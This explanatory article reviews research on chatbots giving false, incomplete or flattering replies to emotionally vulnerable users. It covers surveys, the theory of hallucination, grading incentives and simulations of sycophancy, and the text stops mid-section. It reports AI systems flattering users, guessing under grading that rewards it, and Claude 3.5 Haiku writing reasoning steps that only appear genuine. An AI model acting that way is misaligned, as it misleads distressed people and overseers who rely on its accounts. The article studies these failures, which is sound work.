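# False and distressing replies from AI chatbots to emotionally vulnerable users, and how clinical studies report these risks

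## Who turns to chatbots in distress, and what can go wrong?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write free-form replies on almost any subject. People ask chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets, but also about symptoms, diagnoses, grief and despair, where a bad reply can do harm. A chatbot can confidently state something false, or answer a frightened person in a way that deepens the fear or supports a dangerous belief. Diel, Torous and colleagues note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) that the American Psychological Association and the World Health Organization have both warned about using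 LLM chatbots for mental health.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

An LLM writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After the words "the biopsy showed that the lump was", it might give "benign" a probability of 0.5 and "malignant" 0.3, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this a few hundred times for a 200-word reply. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers, even when the same person asks it twice.

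The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers tune it, first on example conversations and then on human preferences. In the classic version of that last step, people choose the better of two replies to the same message. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well on the second model. Companies now vary this process a good deal, and many products can also search the web before they answer. But the basic process does not check whether statements are true, and the tuning rewards whatever the raters preferred.

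Older chatbots worked differently. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, looked for keywords in the user's message and slotted them into stock questions. If someone mentioned a brother, it could ask to hear more about him. The mental health apps of the following decades were more elaborate, but most still chose among sentences people had written in advance. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out that few studies of these scripted systems made safety a main outcome, largely because the scripts left little room for unexpected replies. A scripted program can misread a message and answer it clumsily, but a clinician can read every sentence it will produce before any patient sees it, which nobody can do for an LLM.

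Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and its rivals, for any use, with no clinical programme around them. Developers make purpose-built chatbots for health uses and usually give them their own instructions, knowledge sources and safety rules. Both kinds may run on the same underlying model. HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot described in a review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with no extra training; its developers wrote instructions that fixed the order of the questions and the scoring. Another system in the review passed everyday conversation to ChatGPT but switched to prewritten messages about crisis lines when it detected a high-risk topic.

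Reviews of chatbots as treatments mostly cover supervised, purpose-built systems, but Diel and colleagues observe that much of the reported harm comes from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. Good results from a supervised system are therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone uses ChatGPT alone.

### How many people use them this way

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Some 22% did so to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, and 18% to ask about something they were uncomfortable talking about. Use fell with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, so the people most likely to be seriously ill were the least likely to ask. Only 5% of the users called the information unhelpful,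 but this measures satisfaction, not accuracy, and people who ask a health question often lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer.

One in ten US adults say they use a chatbot for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which is based on a February survey of 5,119 people. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, as reported in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. A few days later, the health policy organisation KFF began polling 1,343 US adults and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for mental health information or advice, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, since someone who looks up the side effects of an antidepressant is seeking mental health information but not emotional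 support.

Wording matters even more in surveys of young people. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, and 19.2% said they had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. An earlier survey by the same team, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) asked 24,132 pupils in England between February and May 2025 where they had found mental health support in the past year. AI was one of many options listed, from websites to specialist services, and 2.7% chose it. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day may not think of that as support, and Okechukwu and colleagues accept that their approach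 may have produced a conservative estimate. Companionship is a different use, and was rarer in the February survey by Pew Research Center, in which 7% of US adults under 30 said they used chatbots for it.

The shares are higher among people who are already unwell. The most useful figure comes from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed patients as they arrived at a German university hospital's psychotherapy outpatient clinic over six months, instead of recruiting volunteers online. Of 812 patients with at least one diagnosed mental disorder, 30.1% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Among the 197 users who answered a further question, 61.4% had turned to one in what they regarded as a personal crisis, and two-thirds of those said it had not helped. Online samples show higher rates of use. *Toward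 a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a 2025 survey of 499 US adults who identified themselves as having a mental health condition, 48.7% of whom had used such tools for help. Use also seems to rise with severity. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health help from it, compared with almost half of the users in severe distress.

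*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that published estimates of the share of AI users who seek mental health support range from 3% to 70%, so any single figure should be treated with caution. For now, it seems fair to estimate that roughly one in ten US adults, one in five young people, and a third of psychiatric outpatients turn to AI for this support. One in ten US adults is tens of millions of people. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, though outsiders have not verified this.

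### One question and three bad answers

In an invented example, a woman learns on a Tuesday afternoon that she has cancer and will see her consultant again on Friday. That night she types the name and stage of the disease into a general-purpose chatbot and asks what her chances are. In this example, 70 in every 100 people with her disease at her stage are alive five years later (this figure is also invented).

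The chatbot might reply that the five-year survival rate is 30% and credit the figure to a cancer registry that never published it. The tone of the reply would not reveal the error, and she would live with the figure for three nights before anyone who knows better could correct it. When a model makes a fluent, plausible statement that is false or has no support in its sources, the statement is called a hallucination. Psychiatrists have long used the same word for hearing or seeing things that are not there, which is better called a perceptual hallucination wherever the two could be confused.

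The chatbot might instead give the correct figure, that three in ten people with her cancer die within five years, and describe how the disease spreads. Everything it says is accurate, but it does not find out whether she wants a number. It does not explain that survival figures describe large groups of people, many of whom were treated years ago, and that her own outlook may differ. Nor does it suggest asking the consultant on Friday or ringing somebody tonight. A reply that leaves out something the user needs for safety, such as a warning or a referral, contains an omission. The other problems with this reply are timing and tact, which are harder to score.

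In another version, she adds that she feels perfectly well and that the hospital must be exaggerating. The chatbot tells her that she knows her own body best and that with her attitude she will beat this. This reply is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is the most pleasant of the three replies to read, but it could also be the most dangerous if it persuades her to skip Friday's appointment.

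All of these are faults in a chatbot's replies, and they don't necessarily harm the person who reads them. Psychological harm means a worsening of someone's mental state or functioning, such as distress, delusional belief, suicidal thinking or dependence. The woman might dismiss the false 30%, or she might stop sleeping and eating, so a count of bad replies doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Diel and colleagues make the same distinction in their scoping review, which classes hallucination and sycophancy as safety failures that may lead to harm, separate from direct psychiatric harms such as suicidal thoughts.

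### Who is vulnerable, and when

Whether a bad reply does harm depends heavily on who reads it. An emotionally vulnerable user is someone whose illness, crisis, grief, isolation or caring role makes harm more likely. In *AI and psychosis*, the psychiatrist Stephan Taylor tells Gavin that psychosis often begins when a person with an underlying susceptibility meets a trigger, such as a break-up, a bereavement or the loss of a job. Taylor suspects that a chatbot which reinforces dark or strange ideas could be a new kind of trigger, and he worries most about lonely young people who have nobody else to contradict it. This is his clinical judgement, and he had not yet treated such a case, but it fits what surveys show about who uses chatbots. In the English school survey by Okechukwu and colleagues, pupils who were often lonely had about 1.6 times the odds of using AI for support, compared with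 otherwise similar pupils, and those who had ever self-harmed had about 1.4 times the odds. The researchers measured everything at one point in time, so they could not tell whether distress leads pupils to chatbots or chatbots add to distress.

A person may be susceptible to distress for years, but the triggers come at particular times. On Monday, a blunt answer about survival rates would have been trivia to the woman with cancer, but by Tuesday night it could have hurt her. A carer may cope well until the week the patient stops recognising them, and a person with bipolar disorder may be well for months between episodes. A questionnaire at sign-up would miss these people. Developers also cannot count on relatives or doctors to notice the change. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it.

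### What each kind of study can show

In a vignette study, researchers send a chatbot scripted messages and rate the replies. The method is inexpensive, and it is safe because no real user is exposed to the replies. It also allows fair comparison, because every chatbot gets the same messages and the researchers can repeat them many times. The results can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, and roughly how often under those conditions, but not what a reader would have done next. A short script may also miss faults that appear only after hours of conversation.

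A pilot study gives the chatbot to a small number of real people, often for a few weeks and without a comparison group. It shows whether people will use the chatbot and sometimes reveals a failure nobody foresaw. It is weak evidence of benefit or harm, because people tend to enrol when they feel at their worst and many would have improved anyway.

Randomised trials deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to the chatbot or to something else. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the chatbot. To assess safety, researchers need to record adverse events in both groups. An adverse event is any unwanted health occurrence during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it, so researchers can tell whether the chatbot added any only by comparing the groups.

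Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If an event happens to each user with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/*n*. A trial with 100 chatbot users and no suicide attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users. Trials also tend to screen out people in acute danger and keep staff on hand, so their participants differ from the public in the ways that matter most.

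Rare events are easier to find in a health-record study. Researchers search clinicians' notes for patients whose chatbot use appears alongside a change in their condition. The patients are real and the population can be very large, but the notes contain only what the patient mentioned and the clinician wrote down. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, note that chatbot use is not yet a standard intake question and that patients rarely bring it up, so such a study will miss cases. It also cannot easily show whether a chatbot made someone ill or the illness led them to use the chatbot heavily. Case reports, which describe one or a few patients closely, have the same difficulty, and Kahlon and colleagues add that these reports cannot show how common a problem is.

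A scoping review is a systematic search that maps what a literature contains, usually without grading the quality of each study. It is suited to finding out how often researchers looked for harm at all, but not to estimating how much harm there is, because even a subject with many papers may have little data. Of the 119 papers that Diel and colleagues gathered on mental health harms, 32 discussed possible risks in general terms without new data, and only seven dealt mainly with delusions or psychosis.

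## Why does a chatbot state false things with confidence?

In the earlier example, a chatbot gave a woman with cancer a false survival rate and credited it to a registry that had never published it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that ordinary training makes such answers likely. It traces them to the statistics of learning from a limited amount of text and to the way developers grade models afterwards. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all in the wrong season.

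### Errors that come from learning itself

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. False statements in that text are one source of false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model should be expected to make errors even if all the text were true. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, which sounds easier.

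They take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Then they imagine a yes-or-no test. Half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". The proof then sets a lower limit on how often the model will generate errors:

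error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of real text those statements make up.

If the training text never mentions a man's birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as "invalid", which is correct for the wrong dates and incorrect for the true one. Because the true date makes up half the test, the model misclassifies half the items. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model has to name a date, its actual chance of naming a wrong one is 364/365,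 also 99.7%.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, which is what training optimizes for. A model can avoid errors on unlearnable facts only by giving up calibration. For instance, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, though they expect it of a model that has only learned to imitate text.

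A model's expected error rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it almost perfectly, and country capitals appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, and many appear in print only once, perhaps in an obituary. For such arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appeared only once, then about 20% of the facts drawn next will be missing from the sample, and the model can only guess at those. The exact lower bound is reduced by correction terms that shrink as the sample grows. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, they total about two percentage points, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should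 get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

Medicine contains both kinds of fact. Many documents state that smoking causes lung cancer, but the survival rate for one rare tumour at one stage may appear in a single table. A chatbot could therefore be reliable on the general questions people use to test it, but unreliable on the specific question that matters to a patient.

The theory has limits. An earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala did not distinguish true statements from false ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version counted a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, so under this version a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia. The newer work separates valid statements from errors, but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real medical text includes outdated advice and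 quack cures, so the true error rate should be higher than the theory's minimum.

The once-only rule also doesn't explain every hallucination. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, even though other works and web pages usually mention a published paper many times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work for *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is simply worse than a database at storing titles. This weakness, rather than a gap in the training text, may have caused the woman's false registry citation.

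### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers tune the model to behave like an assistant, and several tuning methods reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think much of the remaining hallucination persists because of how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know".

Under the usual grading, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better. It would still be better at 1%. If each wrong answer instead loses L points, the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8L points, which is zero when L is 0.25. With any larger penalty, the model does better to abstain. In general, if the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*,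 the penalty has to be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. For a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could injure someone and calling a pharmacist takes a few minutes, a penalty of 9 seems more appropriate than the usual zero.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how such scoring can affect rankings by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. A penalty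 of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order.

The existence of an incentive doesn't prove that it causes the problem, and outsiders cannot easily see how much weight a company gives to leaderboards when it chooses between two versions of a model. An experiment in the *Nature* paper makes the argument more concrete. Kalai and colleagues ran the SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first unchanged and then with a simple safeguard, which had the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Both fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard every time. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty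 for wrong answers they tried.

The models were also overconfident in this experiment. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error and no safeguard, all four averaged below zero, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Web search and other ways of fetching documents reduce hallucination, but when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

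### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it answers one question and declines another. They find patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to concepts, then change those patterns to see what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company had tuned to decline questions it could not answer.

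The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default, a result they call counter-intuitive. One set of internal features pushes it to reply that it has too little information, whatever the question. If the question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses that default and the model answers. The default stayed on for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin played chess.

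The same misfire can happen without a researcher's intervention. A name may appear in the training data often enough for a model to recognise it, even though the model has learned almost nothing else about the person. The familiarity feature then suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports a closely related finding, that internal directions mark whether a model recognises an entity. Adjusting these directions could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent attributes for things it did not. The directions were found in a model that had only been pretrained, yet they also controlled refusals in the tuned chat version, so tuning had apparently reused an existing signal.

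If medical terms work the same way, the risky cases are drugs and syndromes with familiar names and obscure details. An unfamiliar name would be safer, because the model would be more likely to decline to answer. This is an extrapolation, since Anthropic's examples are about people, and the company warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Still, the work suggests that a chatbot's refusals depend on how familiar a subject is, which is an imperfect guide to whether the chatbot has the particular fact.

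### Why the wording gives no warning

Patients can often tell when a doctor is unsure, because the doctor hesitates, gives a range, or looks something up. A chatbot's wording reveals far less about how uncertain an answer is, because grammar and tone follow regular patterns that a model learns well from its training text. It can write a fluent sentence attributing a figure to a registry whether or not the registry published that figure.

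A model's internal probabilities are more informative than the wording of its replies. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts, which show that calibration weakened after tuning. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities. If a model gives one date a probability of 30% and spreads the other 70% over the rest of the year, the user sees a single date, stated as flatly as one with a probability of 99%.

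Right-or-wrong grading makes this worse because it rewards precise answers. If a question asks for a date, "30 September" can earn a point, while "some time in autumn" usually earns nothing, even if it is true and all the model can support. For a patient, the vaguer answer would often be more useful. If the chatbot had told the woman with cancer that most people at her stage live for at least five years and that her consultant would have better figures, it would have been accurate without giving an exact number.

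### False premises

People's questions often contain mistakes. The woman might confuse the grade of her tumour, which describes how abnormal the cells look, with its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. If a chatbot accepted the mistake, it could give her figures that are accurate but don't apply to her cancer.

A chatbot tends to accept a false assumption in a user's question because it predicts each token from all the text before it, including the user's error, and in most writing the answer to a question goes along with what the question assumed. Tuning can add to this by making the model sycophantic, since human raters may prefer an agreeable reply to a correction. Anthropic found a version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers gave the model a hard mathematics problem and a wrong hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate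 steps that looked like a real calculation.

Some researchers have tested how models handle false medical premises by inserting invented clinical details into the text they give them. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites such work and reports that models produced detailed responses to the fabricated material in up to 82% of cases. This is the worst result rather than the average, and the review does not give the models' names or the test dates, so the figure should not be taken as a rate for the chatbots of late 2026. The tests were also designed to mislead the models. Real questions contain invented details less often, although patients do mishear drug names and misremember test results.

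### An experiment with 2,075 mental health questions

Most people in distress do not word their messages like test questions. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) examined which features of a message make a bad answer more likely. They built each message from four parts they could vary separately: the user's background, the clinical topic, the situation and the emotional tone. A message could include up to three details about the user, such as age group or being a caregiver, and up to two of 12 tones, such as hopeless or confused. The situations came from online peer support forums and lists the team wrote. GPT-4o turned each combination into a first-person question, and experts removed implausible ones.

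The team sent the resulting 2,075 questions to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Three people labelled every answer, and a senior group settled disagreements. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it included incorrect clinical statements or made-up medical resources, and as an omission if it left out important clinical or safety content that a reader could reasonably expect. Of the answers, 134 (6.5%) contained a hallucination and 273 (13.2%) an omission.

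The two kinds of failure clustered in different places, as these figures from Ni and colleagues show for six of the ten topics.

| Topic | Questions | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
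| Administrative and legal | 98 | 0.0% | 6.1% |

Questions about medication have many specific answers that a model can get wrong, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts. Answers to people in crisis were among the most accurate in the study, but more than a third of them left out something important, which a check for accuracy alone would miss.

The analysis of what caused the failures is less clear. In the abstract, Ni and colleagues name context and tone as the features most consistently linked to failure. Their predictive model supports this: longer messages and messages based on real forum posts carried more risk, and hopeless, anxious or confused tones raised the predicted risk of omissions. But they also ran a stricter comparison, pairing failed answers with successful ones whose questions matched on three of the four parts and looking for differences in the fourth.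 Only context differed significantly. Questions that led to hallucinations were slightly longer and harder to read, at a US school grade level of 12.7 compared with 10.1. Questions that led to omissions were also longer and harder to read, and had more ambiguous pronouns, subordinate clauses and medical terms.

Background, tone and topic made no significant difference in the matched pairs. The result for background is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that the model served some groups of people worse than others, although each group appeared in only a few dozen questions. The result for topic is hard to believe because omission rates ranged from 3.7% to 36.2% across topics. The matching discarded many cases (the comparison of contexts kept only 135 of the 273 omissions), so it probably lacked the power to detect some real effects.

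It is also unclear whether long stories caused the failures. The failed questions in the matched pairs were short, averaging about 22 words, against 17 for hallucination controls and 13 for omission controls. Ni and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each failure with very similar questions that had been answered well. It rated ambiguity as the most severe problem for both kinds of failure. A typical example was "How long does depression last?", which does not specify whether it means one episode or the whole illness, or in whom, details a clinician would ask for. Emotional load scored higher for omissions than for hallucinations, 2.46 against 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 3. The GPT-4o analysis covered fewer than half of the hallucinations and a quarter of the omissions, because the rest had no close match.

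The safest reading is that vague or complicated questions raise the risk of a bad answer, and that answers to crisis questions are at high risk of leaving out needed information, though the reason is unclear. The exact rates come from one model's replies to messages that another model wrote, so they may not hold more generally.

### How often current models get health questions wrong

Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so even this experiment, published in 2026, tested a model well behind those people now use. The strongest evidence of improvement comes from other subjects. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and wrong answers dropped sharply between OpenAI's two small models, from 75% to 26%. Much of that drop came from the newer model declining to answer more often, since it was no more accurate. The four leading models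 of late 2025 still had high wrong-answer rates, from 28% to 47%. These figures do not carry over to ordinary health questions, because SimpleQA asks about obscure facts and the researchers ran it without tuning the models' settings.

Measurements of how often chatbots invent medical information are limited. In one study in the review by Adiniaev and colleagues, two models extracted cognitive test scores from clinical notes. GPT-4 invented 3 scores and Llama 2 invented 27, but the comparison favoured GPT-4 because the reference answers were corrected versions of its output. In another study, clinicians checked replies from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to 60 forum posts by dementia caregivers and found no fabricated answers. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, found 21 relevant sources, only five of which tested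 models or reported other empirical work. The review did not combine the results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently. None of these works gives a rate for a 2026 model on health questions. The rate for a current leading model on similar questions may well be below the 6.5% for Llama 3.3, but that is a guess from the general trend.

A high score on a medical test does not show that a chatbot's answers are correct. The leading method now uses rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should include or avoid. Another model checks the answer against each point. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this method catches errors, using answers by OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical tests, including the widely used HealthBench. A different model planted one error in each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason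 to avoid a drug, and left the rest unchanged. The two versions often got the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made almost no difference to the score.

Rubrics can miss false statements because whoever writes them has to anticipate the errors. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics told the two apart mostly through criteria that checked a specific fact. When they removed those criteria, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. A hallucination is often an unexpected extra detail that no criterion covers. Some developers also train models on rubric scores, and that training doesn't penalize errors the rubric misses.

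### Whether readers can catch the errors

An AI grader can miss a planted error even with a checklist, so a frightened person with neither a checklist nor medical training may miss one too. The dementia review contains little direct evidence on this. In one study it includes, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), professionals and care partners rated three chatbots' answers about mild cognitive impairment. The care partners rated accuracy slightly higher, as would be expected if they noticed fewer mistakes, but with only ten raters the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

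Even clinicians disagree about which errors matter. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examine 117 pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version with a planted error. Two reviewers examined each pair. In 80% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 81 of the 117 pairs. They had clinical training and could compare both versions, while a patient sees only one.

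A patient can check a chatbot's claim against another source, which is easier when the answer cites one. In a 2024 comparison that Adiniaev and colleagues summarise, ChatGPT's answers to common questions about Alzheimer's disease scored zero for attribution because they named no references that a reader could verify. The comparison used GPT-3.5. Many current chatbots search the web and link to what they find, but a link helps only if the reader opens it and the page supports the claim.

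Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reader has to know already what a good answer should contain. A reader can check a false survival rate against the true one, but a reply that fails to mention a crisis line contains no statement to check. Ni and colleagues call this a silent failure, because the answer can be coherent and kind and still leave out what the reader most needed.

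## Why do chatbots answer people in distress badly, and how often do they do so in tests?

Ni and colleagues found that more than a third of Llama 3.3's answers to people in crisis left out something important, but they could not determine why from their experiment. Other researchers have tested three possible causes. Tuning may teach chatbots to agree with people, chatbots may miss signs of illness that a user doesn't name, and replies may get worse as a conversation goes on. Some replies pass a safety check but still hurt the person who reads them, and researchers have studied this problem much less.

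### Tuning that rewards agreement

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that the people who rate replies during tuning tend to prefer those that agree with them, and that users spend more time with agreeable chatbots. Sycophancy is therefore a likely side effect of trying to make a chatbot helpful. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a model to sound warm also makes it endorse false beliefs more often.

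In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update after widespread criticism of its sycophancy. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) write in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that reports of users developing delusions stayed rare for about a year after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, until a series of updates had made the model more sycophantic. The timing suggests that sycophancy may have contributed, though they acknowledge that greater press attention may explain part of the rise in reports.

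Sycophancy can also affect people who are not ill. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that sycophantic AI reduces people's intentions to act for others' benefit and promotes dependence. Both effects could matter to someone who is lonely or in crisis, because they may leave the chatbot as that person's main source of advice.

### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

Chandra and colleagues tested whether someone who is neither careless nor disturbed could talk themselves into a delusion with a chatbot's help. They simulated a user who makes no errors of reasoning. She is a Bayesian, meaning she holds each belief with some probability and revises it on new evidence by exactly the amount that probability theory requires.

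In each round of the simulated conversation, the user first voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure of something, she voices it 70% of the time. The chatbot has two relevant facts and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports the opinion she just voiced. The user then revises her belief before the next round.

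Suppose the woman with cancer thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital is exaggerating, when in fact it isn't. In the simulation, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. A misleading fact therefore multiplies her odds on the false belief by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One such fact raises her estimate from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%.

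With an impartial chatbot, 40% of the facts she hears are misleading whatever she believes, so over time she drifts back to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot can do worse without lying, by choosing which of two facts to mention. When she voices the false belief, it can support her if at least one of the two is misleading, which has a 1 − 0.6², or 64%, chance. When she voices the truth, it mentions a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. At 77% confidence in the false belief, the share of misleading facts is 0.77 × 64% + 0.23 × 16%, or about 53%. Above about 71% confidence, most of the facts she hears push her further from the truth, although all of them are accurate. Once she has heard 12 more misleading facts than ones that point to the truth, she is more than 99% sure that the hospital is exaggerating.

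Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies did significantly worse than an impartial one. They cite measurements in which real models were sycophantic in 50% to 70% of replies.

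Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, so a chatbot that never hallucinated could still mislead people. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but she remained at higher risk when sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and she discounted it. When the remedies were combined, the truthful chatbot misled the warned user more often than one that invented facts, probably because selectively chosen facts are harder to detect.

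The simulation proves that this can happen but cannot show how often it does. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, whereas the woman with cancer has a consultant and perhaps a family. People cut off from other opinions are more like the simulated user, which may be one reason isolation seems to matter.

### Signs of illness that chatbots miss

A chatbot may also respond badly because nothing in the message triggers caution. People with psychosis describe a discovery or a mission and ask for help with it, rarely mentioning the psychosis.

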